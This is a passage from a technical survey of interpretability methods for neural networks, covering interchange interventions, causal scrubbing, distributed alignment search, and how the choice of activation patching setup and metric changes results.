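An IIA of 87.5% therefore means little without the baseline score from swapping an idle unit on the same pairs, which here is 81%. If the researcher drew equally from pairs where the output should change and pairs where it should not, that baseline would be 50%.

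Testing only the pairs where the output should change would also be a mistake, because it would miss six of the eight failures of the "$a$ alone" hypothesis. In those six, the algorithm's output stays the same but the network's changes. Both kinds of pair are necessary, and it is better to report their scores separately.

The earliest interchange experiments included a check of this kind. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues found four subsets of their data on which BERT and the algorithm agreed, and noted that each contained many pairs where the swap affected BERT's prediction. Without such pairs, the agreement could have come from swaps that had no effect on its predictions.

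### Hierarchical equality

Some tasks have a much lower baseline because every change to an intermediate variable changes the answer. In hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$), then checks whether $Y_1 = Y_2$.

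Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement this algorithm for triangles, squares and pentagons. Each shape is a vector of two numbers. Four units in the first hidden layer measure the distance $p$ between the vectors in the first pair, and four more measure the distance $q$ for the second pair. Later units compute

$$|p - q| - (1 - \varepsilon)(p + q)$$

for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The result is positive only if exactly one of the distances is zero, which means that exactly one pair matches, so a positive value should give the answer False. (The paper's decision rule assigns positive values to True, which reverses the labels.) The alignment assigns the first four units to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$.

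In one example, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). The correct answer is False for both, since each contains one matching pair and one mismatched pair. Copying $Y_2$ from the source into the base combines the two matching pairs and changes the answer to True, which neither input produces on its own.

Three shapes and four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 single-source interventions on each variable and 531,441 double-source interventions on both. Geiger and colleagues report that their code confirms the abstraction, which the network's design guarantees. A swap with no effect would match the algorithm on only 3,645 of the 6,561 single-source pairs (56%), because any change in $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ reverses the answer. A high IIA is therefore more informative here than on the AND task. When a network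 instead learns the task from examples, the two variables may not be in separate neurons, and researchers have to learn the alignment too.

### A test on natural language inference

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks trained on a larger task. Each example in the Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI) dataset is a pair of sentences, and the network must predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Templates generate the sentences, and a tree-structured algorithm labels each pair by computing the relation first between corresponding words, then between the phrases that contain them, and finally between the sentences.

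The labelling algorithm is a causal model, so there is a hypothesis to test for each phrase. The researchers made simplified versions of the algorithm that each keep one intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases. They then searched for a place in the network where swapping activations had the same effect as swapping that relation in the simplified algorithm.

They used the hardest split of the data, in which the training set contains only the minimum that a simple symbolic model would need to solve the rest. A fine-tuned BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier model, whose architecture copied the algorithm's tree. A bidirectional LSTM trained from scratch got 99.4% on the training set but only 46.3% on the test set.

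The interchange experiments showed that BERT partially implemented the algorithm's causal structure and that the LSTM did not. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), describes BERT as partially representing the relation between corresponding phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". It proposes teaching BERT the full relation with a training method based on interchange interventions.

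The contrast between the two models supports the idea that BERT generalises because it has learned something like the algorithm. But the training objective also rewarded both models for predicting the relation between every pair of corresponding phrases, so BERT did not have to learn these variables from the sentence labels alone. The LSTM's failure is also hard to interpret. It gets most test examples wrong without any intervention, and the outputs of a network that can't do the task will differ from the correct algorithm's whatever its internal structure.

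### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 to test interpretability hypotheses, makes similar swaps but never intervenes on the algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the researcher supplies an algorithm and states which of its variables each part of the network corresponds to. The researcher then works backwards from the output, replacing what passes along every connection in the network. The replacement comes from a random input if the hypothesis treats the connection as irrelevant, and otherwise from a random input on which the algorithm's variable has the same value as on the base. If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements should leave the network's performance intact.

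In the AND network, suppose the claim is that the only thing that matters about $h_1$ is the value of $a$ AND $b$. Scrubbing may then replace $h_1 = 1$ on the base (0, 1, 1) with $h_1 = 0$ from (0, 0, 0), since $a$ AND $b$ is 0 for both inputs, and the output stays 0. Such replacements preserve the output for all 40 pairs of inputs that agree on $a$ AND $b$.

If the hypothesis is that only $a$ matters, scrubbing preserves the output in 28 of the 32 pairs that agree on $a$. The output changes from 1 to 0 in two pairs and from 0 to 1 in two others, so the average stays at 1/8, and a researcher who compares averages would give the wrong hypothesis a perfect score.

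Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that assigns too much information to a component. Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ carries the entire input, and that the output is 1 if this stored input is all ones and $c$ itself is also 1. Scrubbing leaves $h_1$ unchanged, because no other input matches the base on all three bits. It also replaces $c$ only with the same value, so the output never changes and the hypothesis passes. In an interchange test, we can copy $h_1$ from (1, 1, 0) into a base where $c$ is 1. The hypothesized algorithm then outputs 0, because the stored input contains a 0, but the network outputs 1. The two disagree on 4 of the 64 pairs.

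In other cases scrubbing is the stricter test, because it can use a different source for each path out of a component. Suppose a component holds a bit $p$ and an irrelevant bit $d$. One later unit receives $p$ XOR $d$ (1 if the two bits differ), another receives $d$, and the output combines them to recover $p$. Swapping the whole component always transfers $p$ correctly. Scrubbing under the claim that only $p$ matters can send one path a value with $d = 0$ and the other a value with $d = 1$, which flips the output. Whether this should count against the claim is debatable, since the component never sends out two values at once in a normal run.

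In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compare causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and a third method that checks each step of the computation separately. They show that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested scrubbing on synthetic graphs where they knew the true answer. They found that scrubbing could identify correct hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but that it also had limitations. Passing one of these tests is therefore evidence against particular kinds of error, so a researcher has to say which test a hypothesis passed.

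### Inputs that nobody tested

A hypothesis can pass every test on a given set of inputs and still be wrong about the cause. One puzzle posed for the theory uses a model with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model copies $x_1$ to $x_3$ and $x_2$ to $x_4$, then copies $x_3$ to its output, so $x_2$ does not affect the output. The researcher tests only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The proposed algorithm is a chain $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$ that passes one bit along, and the alignment assigns $x_2$ to $Y_1$, $x_3$ to $Y_2$ and the output to $Y_3$.

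The model matches the algorithm in every test, because the two input bits are always equal, so $Y_1$ has the right value, and setting $x_3$ has the same effect as setting $Y_2$. The alignment still presents $x_2$ as the cause of the output. On the input (1, 0), the algorithm would output 0, but the model outputs 1.

People study mechanisms partly to predict what a network will do on new inputs. This account would mislead them, even though a defender of the theory could argue that the algorithm is correct on the inputs it was meant to cover. Adding the condition $x_1 = x_2$ to the explanation prevents the wrong prediction, but the explanation still identifies the wrong variable as the cause on inputs where the condition holds.

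Passing interchange interventions on a finite set of inputs can't show that an algorithm describes a network on every input. For any algorithm that passes, we can construct a network that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently on one other. Generalising from the test therefore requires an assumption about the untested inputs, which the theory of causal abstraction doesn't supply.

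The error in the puzzle is easier to prevent. The same error can occur with the AND network if we test only the four inputs where $a = b$, because the algorithm A AND C, which ignores $b$, agrees with the network on all 16 pairs of those inputs. Testing (1, 0, 1) reveals the error because the algorithm and the network give different outputs. Similarly, when features usually occur together in natural text, researchers have to construct inputs that separate them before claiming that the network uses one and not the other.

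### How precise a sampled score is

Realistic tasks have too many possible swaps to run them all, even within a fixed set of inputs, so a reported IIA is usually an estimate from a sample. If 1,000 random swaps produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That bound applies only to swaps drawn in the same way.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives the number of samples needed to estimate the mean to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

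$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 samples and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445.

This calculation is valid only if the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. People often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary intervals too optimistic. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the researcher can stop at any point. Choosing the best of many locations creates a similar bias. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For 36 locations in BERT, 0.05 would become about 0.0014.

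Asiaee tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing it with reduced versions that keep only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test swapped a random selection of the retained units between two images. For a version that kept the 256 units with the most variable activations, the result depended heavily on how many units each test swapped:

| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated agreement | Agreement of at least 90% certified? |
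|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.689 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | Yes, after 64 samples |

The figure of 64 samples is for a confidence sequence that adapts to how much the scores vary. A sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,141. More samples would not reconcile 0.689 with 0.990, because they describe two different populations of interventions. A paper that reports one without stating the swap probability leaves out a large part of the result.

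The same method also precisely estimates activation patching scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, restoring the clean activations of three name mover heads recovered 0.964 of the clean behaviour on average, with individual scores limited to between 0 and 1. Restoring 13 heads recovered 0.972. After 2,000 samples, the margins of error were about 0.005. These scores reliably estimate a denoising effect, but they don't test what the earlier heads compute, because the name movers' clean activations already contain the answer. Asiaee notes that, in general, the method estimates a chosen quantity but can't establish whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

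### Finding where a hypothesis holds

An intermediate IIA can mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these apart. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs on which the network gives the right answer, so that errors on the task don't count against the hypothesis.
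2. Find a candidate alignment with any standard method.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each input, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions match the algorithm. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections are present. They call such a group a bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The subsets that Geiger and colleagues found in 2020 were an early version of step 3. The classifier in step 4 matters because a search for inputs that agree with each other will find some by chance, and a pattern that extends to new inputs is less likely to be an accident.

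Li and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned to evaluate the logical formula $(o_1 \text{ AND } o_2) \text{ OR } o_3$, where each of the three parts is true half the time. They aligned the final answer with a location in layer 7 and got an IIA of about 0.78. The main bucket consisted mostly of inputs where $o_1$ AND $o_2$ is false. On these inputs the answer depends only on $o_3$, which suggests that the location carries $o_3$ and not the full answer. If so, and if the three parts are independent, a swap would fail when $o_3$ is false in the source and the two inputs differ on $o_1$ AND $o_2$, which happens in 3 cases out of 16. The expected IIA would then be 13/16, or 0.81, close to the measured value.

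They then added $o_1$ AND $o_2$ to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into $o_1$ and $o_2$. This recovered the structure of the original formula. The formula $(o_1 \text{ OR } o_3) \text{ AND } (o_2 \text{ OR } o_3)$ gives the same answers on every input but has different intermediate variables.

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given a list of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with this hypothesis. The consistent pairs mainly involved questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the failures mostly involved statements in the middle. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position.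 Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier given only the position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used features of the model's activations.

A high score inside a bucket still has to be compared with a baseline. In the logic task, the inputs outside the main bucket, where $o_1$ AND $o_2$ is true, also had a high IIA among themselves. But the answer to all of them is True, so swapping the answer between them never changes the algorithm's output.

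The same problem affects a third experiment, in which Li and colleagues looked for the part of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. They learned an alignment intended to isolate language from related facts such as country and time zone, but its IIA on new data was only 14.3%. Bucketing produced groups of English-speaking cities and of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the alignment separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an alignment that carried no information about language could score just as well within these groups. Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that the alignment carries this information, and those swaps mostly failed.

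## Variables spread across many neurons: distributed alignment search

Swapping a whole component is a fair test of a hypothesis only if the component holds the hypothesized variable and nothing else that matters. The hand-built equality network met this condition by design, with separate units for each pair of shapes. In a network that learns from examples, several concepts may be spread across the same neurons. Copying a single neuron's activation then transfers part of each concept, while copying the whole activation vector transfers all of them.

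### Neurons, directions and curved coordinates

Anyone who looks for a variable inside an activation has to assume something about how the network encodes it. The strictest assumption is that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call this assumption localist and see no reason to make it in advance. Connectionist researchers had already argued in 1986 that single neurons can play several conceptual roles.

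A weaker assumption is that each variable occupies a linear subspace, meaning one or more directions in activation space. The variable's value is then one or more weighted sums of neuron activations, and the same neuron can contribute to many variables. The localist assumption is the special case where each direction coincides with a single neuron.

The weakest assumption allows any invertible change of coordinates for the activation, including nonlinear ones. Suppose a network stored one variable as the length of a two-neuron vector and another as its angle. No direction would isolate either variable, but polar coordinates would separate them.

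A failed search under one assumption about how a variable is encoded does not rule out weaker assumptions. If no group of neurons passes the interchange test, the variable may still be encoded as a direction in activation space.

### Swapping coordinates instead of neurons

Geiger and colleagues show this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the AND of two bits. Rounded to two decimals, it is

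$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it outputs true if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The weights rotate the input by 20°, so each neuron mixes both bits. The proposed algorithm copies the bits into two variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and outputs $V_1$ AND $V_2$.

The obvious alignment assigns $h_1$ to $V_1$. To test it, we take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. The algorithm takes $V_1$ = true from the source, keeps $V_2$ = true from the base, and outputs true. In the network, copying $h_1$ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network outputs false and the alignment fails.

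The fault lies in the coordinates. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20° gives

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2 = x_2$$

so each new coordinate holds exactly one bit. A distributed interchange intervention makes the swap in these coordinates. The experimenter re-expresses the base and source activations with an invertible function, replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, converts the result back to neuron values, and lets the network continue.

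For a rotation, this reduces to a short formula. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on the base and source inputs, each with $d$ numbers, and let $R$ be a $d \times k$ matrix whose columns are the $k$ chosen directions, at right angles and of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h = h_b + R\,R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

$R^{\top}$ measures how far the two activations differ along the chosen directions, and $R$ converts that difference into changes to the neurons. The part of the activation orthogonal to those directions keeps its base value. If $k = d$, the formula gives an ordinary patch of the whole activation.

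In the example, $R$ is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The base input (0, 1) produces activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 0) produces (0.94, 0.34). The component along $R$ is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the patch adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base activations and produces (0.60, 1.28). The table compares this patch with cruder swaps. In every row, the algorithm outputs true after the swap.

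| Base, source | What is copied | Resulting $h_1$, $h_2$ | Sum | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 1) | Neuron $h_1$ | 0.60, 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| (0, 1), (1, 1) | Direction $y_1$ | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | Neuron $h_1$ | 0.94, 0.94 | 1.88 | true |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | Both neurons | 0.94, 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | Direction $y_1$ | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

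Copying both neurons fails because it also copies the source's $x_2$. Copying only $h_1$ gives the right answer in the third row by luck. It matches the algorithm on 15 of the 16 pairs of inputs, all except the pair in the first row. Swapping $y_1$ matches the algorithm on all 16.

A rotation separates the two bits here because they are written to perpendicular directions. If the directions were not perpendicular, no rotation of the two neurons would separate the bits, though a general invertible matrix could.

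### Why the theory needed a new kind of intervention

The earlier definition of abstraction relied on hard interventions, which fix variables at constants, but a distributed swap does not fix neurons this way. Setting $y_1$ to 1 gives the first neuron the value $0.94 - 0.34\,y_2$, where $y_2$ keeps the value the network would have computed without the edit. The edit therefore changes both neurons and depends on how the network originally computed them.

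In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues handle such edits with interventionals, which take the old mechanisms of some variables and return new ones. This class is too broad because it includes any edit. For example, it includes flipping a bit, which undoes itself if applied twice, whereas a second hard intervention on a variable overrides the first.

The theory therefore allows only families of interventionals that behave like hard interventions. Edits to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later edit to a variable must override any earlier edit to it. Setting individual digits of a whole number meets both conditions. For example, setting the tens digit of 4,729 to 5 and the units digit to 0 gives 4,750 in either order, as if each digit were its own variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that any invertible re-description of a model yields a family of this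 kind. A distributed swap is thus a hard intervention on the re-described network, so the earlier definition of abstraction applies without change.

### Learning the rotation

In the two-neuron network we could read the rotation off the weights. For a real activation, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that the algorithm ignores. The procedure is:

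1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables, a site in the network (such as the residual stream after layer 10 at the last token), and the number of directions $k$.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its source value, and record the output.
3. Start with random directions at right angles. Patch the network along them with the formula above and compare its output with the algorithm's.
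4. Adjust the directions to reduce the mismatch, and repeat. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.
5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

With $b$ for the base, $s$ for the source, $N$ for the network, $A$ for the algorithm and $V$ for its variable, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(N_{R \leftarrow N(s)}(b),\; A_{V \leftarrow A(s)}(b)\big)$$

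The training loss is small when the patched network assigns high probability to the output that the algorithm gives after the matching swap. To align several variables at once, a researcher gives each variable its own block of directions and can take each variable's value from a separate source input.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, this time with networks that had learned the task from examples. The networks had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and answered perfectly. In the first layer, DAS found directions for the two equality relations with an IIA of 1.00. The learned alignment reached 0.73 when moved to the nearest neuron axes, and a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, so a localist search would have missed the relations.

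The best score in the second layer was 0.67. An algorithm that also solves the task, but whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, scored at most 0.55. These scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three random starts, so they measure how well an alignment can fit more than how well it generalises.

The second task was the entailment problem from 2020, where BERT had matched the algorithm only in part. With 256 directions in layer 9 for the relation between the two differing words and another 256 for the presence of "not", DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 on a fine-tuned BERT. (The paper's brute-force scores for this task repeat the nine scores for hierarchical equality exactly, which looks like a copying error.)

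Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the subspace found for the relation encoded the relation itself. They trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Copying a subspace that stores both "dog" and "mammal" also transfers the fact that one entails the other, even if the network hasn't computed it yet. The perfect score therefore didn't establish that BERT had computed the relation by that point. The same test on the equality network gave about 0.50, so its subspace seems to hold the relation itself.

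### A price comparison in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose $k$, and an activation with thousands of dimensions leaves many values to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this choice with a variant called Boundless DAS. It rotates the whole activation and learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. During training, the boundaries are soft, so a coordinate near one is swapped only in part:

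$$(M_j)_i = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\Big)\cdot\text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\Big)$$

For variable $j$, $M_j$ is the share of coordinate $i$ that the patch takes from the source, and $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ are the learned boundaries. The shares approach 0 or 1 as training lowers $\beta$ towards zero, and Wu and colleagues round them for the final test.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

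| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Both bounds, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The evidence favours the boundary checks. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars also scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. With unrelated text before the instruction, or with "True" and "False" as the answers instead of "Yes" and "No", the highest IIA was still 0.83. Even on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, it was 0.71, which suggests that the model still runs the same checks and goes wrong elsewhere.

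The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not show that a variable is missing, because the network might encode it in a highly non-linear way.

### The freedom to fit

DAS adjusts the alignment to raise the same score that is supposed to test it, whereas a researcher who swaps a chosen neuron fixes the alignment before seeing the result. The rotation matrix for one Alpaca activation has 16.8 million entries, and even choosing a single 8-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation means setting 8 × 4,088 = 32,704 independent numbers. With that many numbers to adjust, the search may find directions that satisfy the training pairs for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

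Both teams measured this risk on untrained networks with random weights. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise IIA on hierarchical equality above chance in small random networks, but IIA rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took this as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The results from the wide networks support a more cautious conclusion, because those networks contained enough random structure for DAS to change the output in the desired way.

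Wu and colleagues repeated the price task on a randomly initialised model of Alpaca's size. DAS reached up to 69% IIA, close to the 66% achieved by always giving the most common answer. It also found directions that pushed the untrained model towards the words "dog" and "give". IIA for all these alignments fell to 0% on the new price range, the other transfer tests and a second random network.

Testing on held-out pairs is the minimum control, and testing on a different kind of prompt is a stronger one. Using a random rotation shows how much of the score comes from the balance of answers, and repeating the search on a random network shows how much comes from the search itself. Splitting a subspace further, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT, tests whether the variable has been named correctly. None of these controls fully rules out directions that steer the output but that the network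 doesn't use in ordinary runs.

### DAS against sparse autoencoders

Researchers long chose their own tasks and metrics, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. In one of its two tracks, methods have to find a given variable in a model's activations, and most tasks use IIA as the score.

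The pairs are designed to separate variables that usually change together. In multiple-choice questions, for instance, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. The base and source can differ in both position and lettering. The model should then output the source's answer letter if a swap transfers the letter, but the base's letter at the source's answer position if it transfers the position.

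Besides DAS, Mueller and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), individual neurons, and the whole vector. An SAE is a separate network that learns, without any hypothesis about the task, to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. For the SAE features, principal components and neurons, the team learned a mask that selects which ones to swap. The table gives the mean IIA over layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

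| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | A city's continent, Llama-3.1-8B | Carried digit, Llama-3.1-8B | Carried digit, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

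DAS did best in most of these tests, as expected, because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to learn its directions. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since the same kind of mask selects from both. SAE features did no better than neurons overall, so training an SAE first brought no advantage for known variables like these.

The benchmark also revisited the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, which carry a position signal and a name signal. Assigning whole heads to each signal partly separated the two signals, with heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 assigned to position and head 8.10 to the name. Learned directions within the heads separated them better, reducing the mean squared error for the name signal from 2.82 to 2.08.

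In the algorithm for 17 + 25, a carried 1 makes the tens digit 4. Replacing the carried 1 with the carried 0 from 30 + 47 should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. Gemma's scores on this test, however, were at chance and Llama's were low, so the models may have no variable for the carried digit, or may encode it non-linearly.

In a follow-up competition, one team submitted variants of DAS with non-linear steps. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the simpler variant raised the mean score for a city's continent in Llama from 75 to 84 but left the score for the carried digit at 53. They warn that an expressive enough map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

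### Months and days in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS as one step in a longer argument about how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Earlier work had found that the model represents months on a circle, so it might answer by moving around that circle.

They trained DAS separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, looking for the starting item, the offset and the answer at the last token. Eight directions were enough for months and weekdays. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting item or the offset with over 95% accuracy on the three cyclic tasks. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while accuracy for the answer reached 100%. This indicates that the layer 18 MLP combines the two inputs.

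If the model adds ordinary numbers at this point, the answer subspaces should be interchangeable between tasks. Feucht and colleagues patched from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered February, the month that corresponds to 14, as predicted. Over all three cyclic tasks, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14 or, oddly, 114. Over all month questions, these patches produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and they never produced a month.

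DAS was not trained on any of these mixed pairs, so they are a much harder test than held-out pairs from the same task. The patches also had different effects for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

As further evidence, Feucht and colleagues used the weights to pick out 28 of that MLP's neurons (0.2%) whose outputs point strongly into the addition subspace. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other MLP neurons instead cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that compute the sum modulo 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A model that computes the sum this way doesn't need a separate carried digit, which may be why the benchmark barely detected one in Llama.

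## How the replacement activation and the metric change the result

A patching result always describes a contrast. For instance, it can show that a head affects the choice between "Mary" and "John" when we replace its activation on one sentence with its activation on another. The replacement activation sets one side of the contrast, and the metric determines which differences in the output count.

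The choice of corrupted prompt can change which components appear to matter, even on the same task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI sentences in two ways. When they changed only the second "John", denoising single heads missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause, nearly every variant of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" alters which of two names is correct, so patching traces the signal that selects a name. Changing the names in the first clause while keeping their positions makes patching trace the names themselves, which the name movers copy.

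Some researchers build the contrast into their data. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when a program's comments or function names contradict its code. They wrote 45 short Python programs and made two variants of each, one with altered code and one with an altered comment or name. Patching between a program and its first variant traces information about the code, while patching between the program and its second variant traces the misleading cue.

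### Which replacements an input could produce

The usual replacements differ in how close they stay to anything the network does by itself.

| Method | What the experimenter inserts | Does some input produce that value? |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap (resample ablation) | An activation from another sentence | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, as in causal tracing | A clean activation, into a run with noise added to its embeddings | Yes, but no text produces the surrounding run |
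| Mean ablation | An average over many sentences | Usually not |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Usually not |

Even a token swap guarantees only that each inserted activation, taken alone, is one the model produces on some input. Patching one head's clean output into an otherwise corrupted run usually creates a combination of activations that no input produces.

### Noise and swapped tokens

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. Their factual prompts formed 145 pairs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. But on some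 arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token swaps gave the more concentrated result.

The two methods also selected different heads on IOI. When the metric was the probability of the correct name, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Adding noise to the same token detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. The noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that normally helps, look harmful.

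Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study. On clean sentences, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After a token swap they behave the same way with the names exchanged, but under noise their attention is split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. This alone is weak evidence, since a natural sentence that repeats no name would also give them little basis for favoring one. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only 0.49 of it under noise, so something else in the noised run was still disturbing the name movers. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, but they recommend token swaps wherever suitable pairs exist.

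Different natural replacements can also give different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.509 between the noising and denoising rankings on IOI when the corrupted sentences had three unrelated names, and 0.919 when they swapped the two names. For six heads, they moved the patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction term grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

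### Probability and logit difference

Probability is a poor metric for finding components that hurt performance, because it can't fall below zero. After the token swap, the network gives the original correct name a probability of only 0.03, so patching in a head that works against this name can lower its probability by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, scored −0.022, so they missed it, although they detected it using the logit difference. With three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, the correct name's probability started at 0.0005, and they missed both negative name movers when using probability.

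The metric also affects where a fact seems to be located. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subjects of factual prompts, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens if measured in probability, and 1.22 times if measured in logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the metric changed which tokens had the larger effect.

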